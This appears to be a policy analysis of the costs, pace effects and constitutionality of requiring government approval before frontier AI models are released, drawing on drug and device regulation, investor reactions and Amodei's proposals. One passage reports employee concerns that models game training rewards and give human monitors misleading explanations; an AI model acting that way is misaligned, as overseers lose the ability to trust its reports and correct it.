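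The two delays of summer 2026 were the expensive kind, in which the government holds back one company while its competitors carry on. OpenAI's 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 took up about 7 percent of a six-month selling life, and Anthropic's 19-day suspension took up about 11 percent.

### Why a known deadline is cheaper

Two agencies could both average 30 days per review, one by always taking exactly 30 and the other by finishing three reviews in four in 10 days and taking 90 for the rest. The developer might also have 20 days of its own launch preparations to do while officials test the model.

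The predictable agency delays the launch by 10 days, which costs $200 million at $20 million a day. The unpredictable agency's quick reviews end before the company is ready, so they cause no delay but don't bring the launch forward. Its slow reviews delay the launch by 70 days. The average delay is 17.5 days, which costs $350 million, even though its average review is no longer than the predictable agency's.

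The developer also has to reserve chips to serve its new customers. If these cost $5 million a day and are booked from the planned launch date, a slow review leaves them idle for 70 days. Averaged across all models, this adds about $88 million per model, though the developer could probably rent some of the chips out. With a fixed date, it could book the chips to start on that day.

A cautious developer could submit every model 90 days early, but officials would then be testing an unfinished version. A deadline after which a model is deemed approved, as in the American AI Security Act, solves this problem for the company, but an open-ended approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's does not.

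Refusal costs more than delay but should be much rarer. If officials wrongly turned down one safe model in 50, and the company never got to sell it, the average loss would be $72 million per model, which a large developer could absorb. That calculation assumes that officials' mistakes are random, which may not be true for a company that has quarreled with the government. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was fighting in federal court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" while also putting export controls on its models. An investor in Anthropic would have to estimate the chance of another quarrel as well as the chance that a model is dangerous.

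### Lessons from cancer drugs

The best evidence on delay comes from medicine, where economists have compared similar products under different rules. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) examines cancer trials between 1973 and 2011. A drug company usually files its patent early and gets 20 years of protection, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. Trials take longest for patients who are likely to live longest, because researchers have to wait to see whether the drug extends their lives. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took three years, while one for early-stage disease took 18.

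Cancers with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials. This could be because early cancers are harder to treat or because fewer patients want the drugs. To check, economists looked at leukemias and lymphomas, where the FDA accepts blood cell counts as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait for deaths. These cancers had 112 percent more trials than others with similar survival rates, and among them, better survival was not associated with fewer trials. Long waits also seemed to discourage private companies more than public funders.

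Cancer drug trials provide strong evidence that delay reduces private research. Researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials on cancers that had already spread, where short trials are typical, and around 6,000 on cancers that had not. The size of the effect depends on how much of a product's selling life the delay uses up. One 18-year trial left about two years of a 20-year patent. A three-year trial used 15 percent of the patent, close to the 17 percent that a 30-day review takes from a model with a six-month life. A fixed 30-day review therefore seems unlikely to drive developers away, but an open-ended one could use up a share of a model's life closer to that of the 18-year trial.

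The analogy is loose because AI developers rely much less on patents. Their advantage lasts until a competitor releases its next model, which might take more or less than six months.

In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) studied the opposite change, a speedup in drug reviews after the 1992 law on FDA fees and deadlines. Using 662 drug approvals from 1979 to 2002, they estimated how much longer each review would have taken without the law. Review times were already falling by 2 percent a year, and they estimated that the law added 6 to 7 percent a year to that decline at first and 3 to 4 percent a year after its renewal in 1997.

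Faster reviews were worth about $11 billion to drug makers, or 1.2 percent of their returns on these drugs. The published version of the study, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, lowered the estimate to between $7 billion and $11 billion. The FDA withdrew 2 to 3 percent of drugs for safety reasons both before and after the law, so there was no clear sign that faster reviews had made approvals less safe.

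The most useful lesson for AI may be that companies can gain more than they spend by paying for more reviewers. The first fee for drug companies was $100,000 per application, and Philipson and colleagues estimated that selling earlier was worth $39 million per drug. They did not measure whether companies then spent more on research. A few months' delay makes a small difference to the total revenue of a drug, which sells for many years, but it could take up most of an AI model's useful life.

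### Going first with a new device

High-risk medical devices resemble frontier models in that the regulator often has no standard method for testing them. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), Stern examined three decades of FDA device approvals and found that the first device of a new type spent 34 percent longer in review than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. In a later published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she put the cost of that delay at more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a device to market.

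Unfamiliar technology doesn't seem to have caused the delay. The FDA had understood implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, since the 1980s. Yet when a modified version fell into a new administrative category, the first device in that category still waited longer for approval. Telling companies what to submit helped. After the FDA published its criteria for nine types of device, approval times for later devices fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. The agency had already reviewed several devices of each type by then, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

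This finding applies well to AI. Almost every frontier model is the first of its kind in some respect, and the White House has kept its framework for reviewing them private. Publishing the criteria would probably do more for investment than shortening the review by a few days, and it would cost the government very little.

Rogers studied 12 types of medical device, including daily-wear contact lenses, that the FDA moved on its own initiative from its strictest regulatory category to a middle one. Patents and new submissions for these devices rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to those for similar devices whose category stayed the same. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

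Those percentages start from a low base. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which responds to an earlier draft, Matthew Fiedler calculated that they amount to about 15 more patents a year for each type of device, from a base of eight, and 2.3 more new devices a year, from a base of 0.5. The FDA also loosened rules for devices it already considered relatively safe, and Rogers says the results describe improvements to existing technology rather than radically new products. The results support loosening a rule once officials understand the risks, but they are weaker evidence against checking a new kind of model the first time. A saving of about $50 million per device would also mean little to a company that spends billions on data centers.

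### European evidence

*The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review article, reports that until recently the claim that the EU's newer device regulations discourage innovation rested largely on surveys of manufacturers. The review also describes an economic model in which giving the highest-risk devices three more years of patent-like protection would raise development for the European market by about 13 percent. Much of that figure depends on the assumptions chosen for the model, but the mechanism is the one Budish and colleagues found in cancer research.

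The other comparison is closer to AI because it involves software companies. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States around May 2018, when the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect. European start-ups raised less money relative to American ones, through fewer and smaller deals. But if some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, the gap would overstate how much investment was lost. The study also covers only the first months, when companies were still working out what the law required.

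The GDPR imposes continuing duties on almost any business that handles personal data, but it doesn't require official approval before a product launches. A frontier AI law could cover a dozen companies and exempt ordinary start-ups. The GDPR study is therefore better evidence of how broad, unclear rules affect investment than of how licensing would.

None of these industries resembles frontier AI, in which a handful of companies build enormous data centers. A data center lasts for years and serves many models, and its chips can run an older model while a new one is under review. A month's delay would therefore rarely decide whether a company builds one, but a serious chance that it could not sell its best models at all might stop it from building.

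### Could approval raise demand?

Requiring approval might raise AI developers' revenue as well as their costs. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares medical devices in the United States with those in Europe, where the rules required less testing. Testing delays a device and raises the cost of launching it, but it also reduces buyers' doubts about quality. Grennan and Town found signs that buyers learned valuable information from the stricter American requirements. In their model, the American rules were about as strict as needed to maximize total benefit, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

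AI customers would probably learn less from an approval than doctors do, because a business can try a model on its own work, whereas a short trial can't show how long a stent lasts. Frontier reviews also look mainly for dangers to outsiders, such as help with weapons, so passing one is weak evidence that a model reads contracts correctly. Customers could learn more from an approval about whether an AI agent will behave reliably. A bank worried that an agent might break into a supplier's network could reasonably pay more for one that had passed a government test.

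In the worst case in the table, a company loses 30 of its 180 selling days and would need daily sales to be 20 percent higher over the remaining 150 days to make up the loss.

Government control can also make customers more cautious. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might need controls to keep foreign employees from reaching a restricted model, including through software that sends it requests automatically. A company deciding whether to build its products on a frontier model now has to consider the risk that the government will withdraw the model. Approval would reassure such customers only if it were hard to revoke without good evidence.

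### How investors took the June suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave investors an early example of what a refusal might be like. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention. He predicted a "chilling effect" on research, saying that OpenAI might hesitate over its next model if a similar order could cost it billions, and that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. Linthicum also expected the dispute to end within 48 hours, but it lasted two more weeks. OpenAI still planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly ten days later and held back only when officials asked it to.

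A contract that tracks the value of Anthropic's shares, which did not yet trade publicly, fell 3.7 percent after the US government's shutdown order, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. But traders had only about $8.6 million at stake in the contract, so a few sellers could have caused the drop.

Anthropic's revenue figures are not much more helpful. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, notes that two readings about two and a half months apart cannot isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, too short a time for many customers to depend on it. The effect on Mythos 5 may have lasted longer because, according to MLex's (2026) summary of the company's statement, Anthropic was still working with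 the government to extend access to foreign and other partners when the controls ended.

The order could also delay Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. A company must first file an S-1, a document describing its business and main risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In June, before Anthropic had filed, the forecasting company FutureSearch expected the S-1 to describe the order as an unusual risk, because it showed that the government could switch off the company's top product at short notice. Regulators would examine that part of the filing closely, which could push the listing into 2027. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list by May 21, 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent.

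Yet its median forecast of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing rose to $1.09 trillion. On this forecast, the suspension was more likely to delay investment than to reduce it. The order that prompted the forecast ended on June 30, which would have removed part of the risk.

Securities filings are weak evidence about investment. Companies tend to list every serious risk they can identify, because shareholders can sue over one they left out. A warning that new laws could delay releases does not show how likely the company thinks such laws are, or whether any investor put in less money because of that risk.

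### The share-price falls of September and November

On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and other AI executives agreed, technology shares fell around the world. Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent, AMD 4 percent, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Losses were steeper earlier in the day, when an index of chip companies was down 6 percent.

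Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, some of the biggest buyers of chips, rose that day because investors had begun to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from companies that could profit by cutting it. A slowdown could therefore reduce investment and raise some developers' profits at the same time. Falling investment hurts Nvidia but does not necessarily harm the whole industry.

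The fall in stocks that day had several other causes. OpenAI's Sam Altman had just said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Investors were also worried about AI companies' growing debts and high borrowing costs, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. Mint's *US market crash* reported that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates for the first time in more than three years.

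Even the part that came from the executives' warning is weak evidence about the effects of an approval law. The executives wanted to slow the development of more capable models, which would reduce chip orders, but a developer waiting for approval has already bought the chips and trained the model. Debt makes the wait harder to bear, because lease and loan payments fall due whether or not the model is on sale. A company that owes $10 billion a year in such payments would pay about $820 million during a 30-day review, mostly from what its older models earned.

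A later drop in AI spending wouldn't prove that regulation had caused it. On the day tech stocks fell in September, CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reported that the research firm Capital Economics already expected the AI bubble to burst in 2027 and take the S&P 500 down by more than 20 percent.

The fall on November 5 was larger, with the Nasdaq Composite losing 5.5 percent two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The election probably played a part, but Reuters reported that investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Their concern about the Democrats was that they might slow data center construction, a different policy from licensing models. An approval law would still face Trump's veto.

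Nvidia's share price became even harder to interpret that month. Lau and colleagues describe the company losing roughly $1 trillion in market value after events unrelated to the election. Changes in its share price could therefore reflect those events, and the push for tighter chip export controls that followed, as well as the election.

A cleaner test would need news that changed only the odds of an approval law, and a comparison of companies the law would cover with similar ones it wouldn't. Even then, the effect might be too small to detect. If the law would cut a company's value by 2 percent, and one day's news made the law five percentage points more likely, the shares should fall by 0.1 percent, whereas Nvidia's fell by more than 3 percent on September 14.

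### Smaller firms and the likely winners

Approval rules tend to discourage small companies from going first. In Stern's data on heart devices, companies short of money made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of pioneers than of followers. Rogers found that when the FDA relaxed its rules, the number of new companies entering each device type rose by 600 percent, from about one every ten years to about seven. Most of the extra devices still came from established companies, according to Fiedler.

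A narrow threshold would exempt most small companies, so a mid-sized developer with one large model and limited cash would be most at risk. If it spends $10 million a month and has $120 million in the bank, a 60-day review would use up a sixth of its money. An open-ended review could bankrupt it before officials decided, whereas a large competitor could keep selling its older models. Venture investors expect most of their investments to lose money, so a 1-in-50 chance of refusal would probably worry them less than a wait with no end date. Congress could copy the FDA's fee waivers for small companies, but a deadline for reviews would matter more.

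Delaying a model's release would also delay start-ups that build on it. A firm that sells legal software might have to wait an extra month for the better model it needs. The firm would lose less if it knew the release date, because it could plan its own launch around that date.

Among the large developers, the company in second place could gain the most. Suppose a leader finishes a model with a new ability 60 days before its closest rival. If the rival's review takes 30 days and the leader's takes 34 percent longer, as reviews did for the pioneering devices Stern studied, the leader waits about 40 days and its lead shrinks to 50 days. At $20 million a day, the leader loses about $200 million in sales. The rival also benefits from what officials learned about testing the new ability during the leader's review. Investors might then put less money into being first and more into catching up quickly.

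Developers not covered by the law would gain too. A company selling a distilled model just under the compute threshold could reach customers a month earlier than the company that made the original. Foreign developers of open-weight models could also reach customers earlier, because they would not have to wait for an American review. Independent testers would gain a new market, especially under the MONITOR Act.

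It is less certain whether the largest companies would gain overall. Critics who fear regulatory capture point out that these companies would face fewer newcomers, but their own releases would also be delayed while they waited for permission. If Congress required permission only from the five biggest developers and not from their nearest competitors, the five could lose more from delay than they gained from reduced competition.

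## Effects on the pace of frontier development

A review can delay a model's release without slowing the technology behind it. The difference depends on what the developer does while it waits.

### Later dates or slower progress

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days, and a law makes it wait 60 days before releasing each one. If its researchers start training the next model on schedule, every release comes 60 days late, but the releases are still 180 days apart, so the delay doesn't grow over time. The delays add up only if the company waits to start training each model until it has released the previous one.

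| Model | Release with no wait | 60-day wait, training continues | 60-day wait, training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| Third | Day 360 | Day 420 | Day 540 |
| Seventh | Day 1,080 | Day 1,140 | Day 1,500 |

In the last column, the company's rate of progress falls by a quarter, and its seventh model is 420 days late.

Most developers would probably resemble the middle column, because a release rule doesn't stop them from training and they overlap their projects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, all unreleased when outside researchers studied the company.

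The rate of frontier development falls if the next model depends on something that the wait for permission delays, most obviously money. If competitors did not have to wait, a 60-day hold would cost a developer a third of the revenue from a model that would otherwise sell for six months. A company that paid for training out of that revenue would have to train a smaller model or start later. The loss would be far smaller if every developer had to wait, and the largest developers could borrow or sell shares to cover it.

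Customers find failures that a company's own staff miss, and developers use those findings to train the next model. With a 60-day wait before release, the findings could arrive too late for one training run and be used in the following one instead. Employees and preview partners would supply some of the same information during the wait.

The wait could even speed up research, because chips that a company had reserved for serving customers would be idle for 60 days, and many of them can also train models or run experiments.

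The closest thing to a real test is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic lost ground to competitors in the market, but its research clearly did not slow to a crawl, since its models were improving faster than ever that year. Nobody knows how fast they would have improved without the hold, and Anthropic is only one company.

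### Progress that nobody outside can see

Under S. 2938, a developer could use a new model for its own research as soon as training ended, because the ban on deployment covers only access outside the developer's custody. The Energy Department might well learn of this use, since the bill requires the department's plan for Congress to cover the "automated AI development capabilities" of the systems it tests, but officials could not order the company to stop.

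A strict release rule could also encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. If releasing a model meant months of review and a possible refusal, a company might sell a weaker distilled model and use the stronger one internally. It would give up some revenue, but its researchers would have a tool that competitors couldn't buy, study or copy.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep future frontier models for internal use only for safety reasons, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes the debate, summarizing Axios's November interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. The employees worry that models learn to game the rewards used in training and that the strongest ones give their human monitors misleading explanations. The unreleased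 models are well ahead of anything on sale. With the help of one of them, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course in which companies would offer their strongest systems only through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. Offering them this way would still count as deployment under S. 2938.

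Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, since Business Today reports that Axios linked the attack to unreleased models. The attack hit a company other than the models' developer, and a check before release would have come too late to prevent it.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best evidence on internal use is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is based on the same 11 weeks of access as METR's second review of Anthropic's risk report. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

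The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It attributed most of the speedup in October 2026 to AI that helps Anthropic's researchers, who still directed the work, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

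Employees reported much larger gains in their own productivity. Those who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as on average from 2021 to 2025.

AI can make a company's employees 12 times as fast while only about doubling the company's overall speed. For example, if half the time on a research project goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments, making the people 12 times as fast without shortening the experiments makes the whole project about 1.85 times as fast. This is one possible explanation for the gap between the two figures. Another is that the 12 is exaggerated, since it comes partly from informal polls on the company's chat system.

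METR said its estimate could be too high because the index favors tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, compute or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

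Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a competitive interest in keeping the causes secret.

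Public evidence points the same way but less clearly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the acceleration may not have come from AI helping with research. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Peter Wildeford argues that the faster pace shows up only when unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz thinks the pattern in public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in speed.

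If Wildeford is right, lawmakers who track only releases will underestimate how fast AI is advancing. A 60-day wait before release would also have done almost nothing to reduce the speedup METR measured, because Anthropic's staff were using the models long before customers could.

### Amodei's outline

In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). By November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted the law to apply much earlier than release.

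Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* details Amodei's five principles. Under these principles, frontier companies, but not smaller ones, would assess their security and monitoring and the model's alignment whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.

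The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei says models can't do this yet but might be able to soon. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the next frontier models, but could use it for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait.

Suppose the research for the next model would take 180 days with the old model's help. The table shows how long that research would take if researchers could switch to a new model that makes them 1.5, 3 or 6 times as fast.

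| Wait before the new model may help | 1.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 6 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 125 days | 69 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 140 days | 100 days | 80 days |
| 90 days | 150 days | 120 days | 105 days |

At today's modest speedups, even a 90-day wait adds only a month. The wait matters much more if self-improvement accelerates sharply, because it would prevent a company from building several generations of models within a few months. The design seems sensible for people who fear a sudden acceleration, but it does little for those who think the current pace is already too fast. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in the outline would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating," as Common Dreams reported. The table supports this, since a company whose researchers became six times as fast would still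 finish its next model in 80 days, instead of 180, under a 60-day wait.

A rule that allowed only safety work with a new model during the wait would be hard to enforce. A researcher could use the model to make training more stable and call that safety work. An examiner inside the company might notice, but an official who saw only finished models could not.

The fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute and would let an agency such as CAISI set the thresholds, but he proposes no figures. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's forecast or test the model at intervals during training.

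In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported the principles in Amodei's essay but doubted that testing and risk reports would have "teeth." Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the essay but distrusted Anthropic, pointing out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted, the company's own October draft, did none of what the essay recommends. Amodei says he will make such legislation one of his top priorities. Whether his lobbyists support a particular bill in 2027 would be a good test of that commitment.

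### Anthropic's own delay

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security work.

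Unlike a wait before release, a pause in training delays research. A single six-week pause would set progress back by only six weeks, but if the company paused that long for every model on the 180-day schedule used earlier, its progress would slow by about 19 percent.

A software engineer who uses coding agents daily complained on the blog Tech Trenches that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day training starts. The engineer also noted that Anthropic's October 26 securities filing had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month." The disclosure makes the pause more believable, because a false statement in a filing carries legal risk, but it also means Anthropic made the decision well before the November essay.

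Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the lower speed to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once full self-improvement began. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers would keep working with the older model during each wait.

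### When delay is the purpose

Many supporters of a permission requirement see slower progress as its main benefit, while opponents see it as a drawback. In a September poll that AP reported, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast." In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, said a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

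Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for slowing AI development rather than halting it, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. Amodei also explains the downside of slowing down. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade.

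Suppose AI will eventually save a million lives a year through better medicine. If a review delays this by 60 days, about 164,000 people die whom AI would have saved. If the same delay lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 48,000, it would save slightly more lives than that on average, counting only people alive today. People who take extinction risk seriously will therefore find almost any delay that reduces it worthwhile, while people who don't will consider only the deaths the delay causes.

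Delaying releases gives safety researchers no extra time if developers continue training models internally. But the advance warning would give banks and hospitals 60 days to fix their software before each new model reached the public, and officials could also use the time to prepare.

Some supporters of a slowdown reject case-by-case approval. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that nobody knows how to reliably judge what dangers a model will pose. They feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." Their argument supports a general halt, which would require the agreement of governments that currently want the opposite.

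### What a slower United States would give China

Trump and his allies argue that American AI development must keep accelerating because China will not wait. Amodei partly shares this concern. He opposes halting development entirely because he thinks "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to a January 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. The estimate compared released models, so the American lead could be larger when unreleased models are included, if American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones.

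A 60-day wait before release would cut a seven-month lead in the market to about five months but would not change the lead in the laboratories. A rule that slowed research would be more serious. If American progress fell by a quarter, as in the example where training stops, and Chinese companies kept up the old pace, they would close a seven-month gap in 28 months.

Chinese developers might slow down under a permission requirement, because some of their progress comes from distilling American models, and they can't distill a model that is still under review. Amodei would add tighter controls on chip exports and on China's use of foreign data centers. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he is probably right if the wait is 60 days.

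Open-weight models from abroad are a bigger problem for a release rule, because no American agency can stop their publication or recall them. Anthropic, for example, listed the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 among the models that could match the Fable 5 exploit demonstration.

A US check can delay the public spread of a dangerous ability by roughly the length of the gap, but it probably can't prevent it. Seven months is enough time to fix many software flaws but not to rebuild a hospital network. The delay helps less against biological weapons, where defenses such as vaccines and better screening of DNA orders usually take years.

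### China's own check before launch

Chinese companies need official clearance too. Since August 15, 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers nearly every general chatbot. A company tests its own model and applies to its provincial internet regulator, which runs further tests and passes the file to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

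Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. Most of the risks concern content, starting with anything that violates "core socialist values." The standard mentions dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the required tests barely cover them.

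Chinese authorities cleared the first group of chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, about two weeks after the rules took effect. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 600 by late 2025. Companies that build a product on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure. The 238 services registered in 2024 were almost five times the 50 or so frontier models a year that American examiners might face, although the Chinese examination is much narrower.

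China's rules set no deadline for a decision. Chinese consultants commonly tell clients to expect three to six months. In 2024, an employee of a Hangzhou company said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, staff had asked other companies what to change, and the whole process had taken months. Unpredictable waits like this are the most harmful kind for developers.

The clearest effect in China is censorship. Chinese chatbots avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and some begin an answer and then delete it. Foreign companies have also had trouble releasing AI products there. Apple introduced its AI features in the United States in October 2024 but still did not offer them in mainland China at the end of 2025, despite a partnership with Alibaba. Trade tensions may explain part of the delay.

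An effect on the pace of frontier development is much harder to find. In January 2025, while China's registration system was fully in force, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best released model at the time. Chinese companies blame their lag on a shortage of advanced chips far more often than on the regulator.

The system's limits help explain this. The rules exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China, so laboratories can train and use new models while an application is pending. Companies with registered services also seem able to release new versions every few months without a long wait each time. A company that publishes weights for people in other countries is arguably not offering a service to the Chinese public, so the models that most worry American officials may reach American users without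 any check in China.

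## Whether the government may lawfully require permission

Congress has broad power over products that cross state lines, so it can require approval of drugs and aircraft. Frontier models are a harder legal case because they produce language, and because the file that makes a model valuable is usually a trade secret. No court has ruled on a license requirement for AI models, since Congress has never passed one. Lawyers have to argue from older disputes over encryption, film censorship, pesticides and driver's licenses.

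### Whether releasing a model is speech

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block speech in advance. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law requiring permission first is a prior restraint, and the government must meet strict conditions for courts to uphold it.

The closest case concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department classified it as a munition and told him he needed a license to "export" the program and, at first, even his paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for a divided three-judge panel, ruled for him. She found that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. She also found that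 officials had almost unlimited discretion. They were supposed to decide an application within 90 days, but they could refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court.

*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow and expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. A few months later, the court's judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew her opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999, order by Chief Judge Hug). The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the larger panel never ruled. But two other appeals courts have since agreed that computer code can be speech.

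Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a license requirement could survive a legal challenge. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much tighter limits on AI, so they are sympathetic to licensing. They think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, which are machine instructions that no person reads.

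Even if courts did protect models, Mark and Scher expect them to treat licensing more leniently than an outright ban. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship system but described how a lawful one could work. Drawing on that case and later ones, Mark and Scher say a licensing law should set clear standards, require prompt decisions, give applicants access to a judge, and make the government justify each refusal.

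The legal test also depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule does not single out particular topics or views, the government needs only an important goal and a rule substantially related to it. Courts have upheld limits on software for copying DVDs and for making untraceable guns under this test. A rule that targets what a model writes must pass a much harder test, which requires a compelling goal and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think a rule to prevent biological weapons could pass. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was near.

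Two steps in this argument are weak. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and write that *Bernstein* denied object code protection, but Judge Fletcher's opinion left that question open. *Holder* involved help given directly to terrorist groups, and the Court said people could still speak independently on the same subjects. Publishing weights publicly looks more like independent speech.

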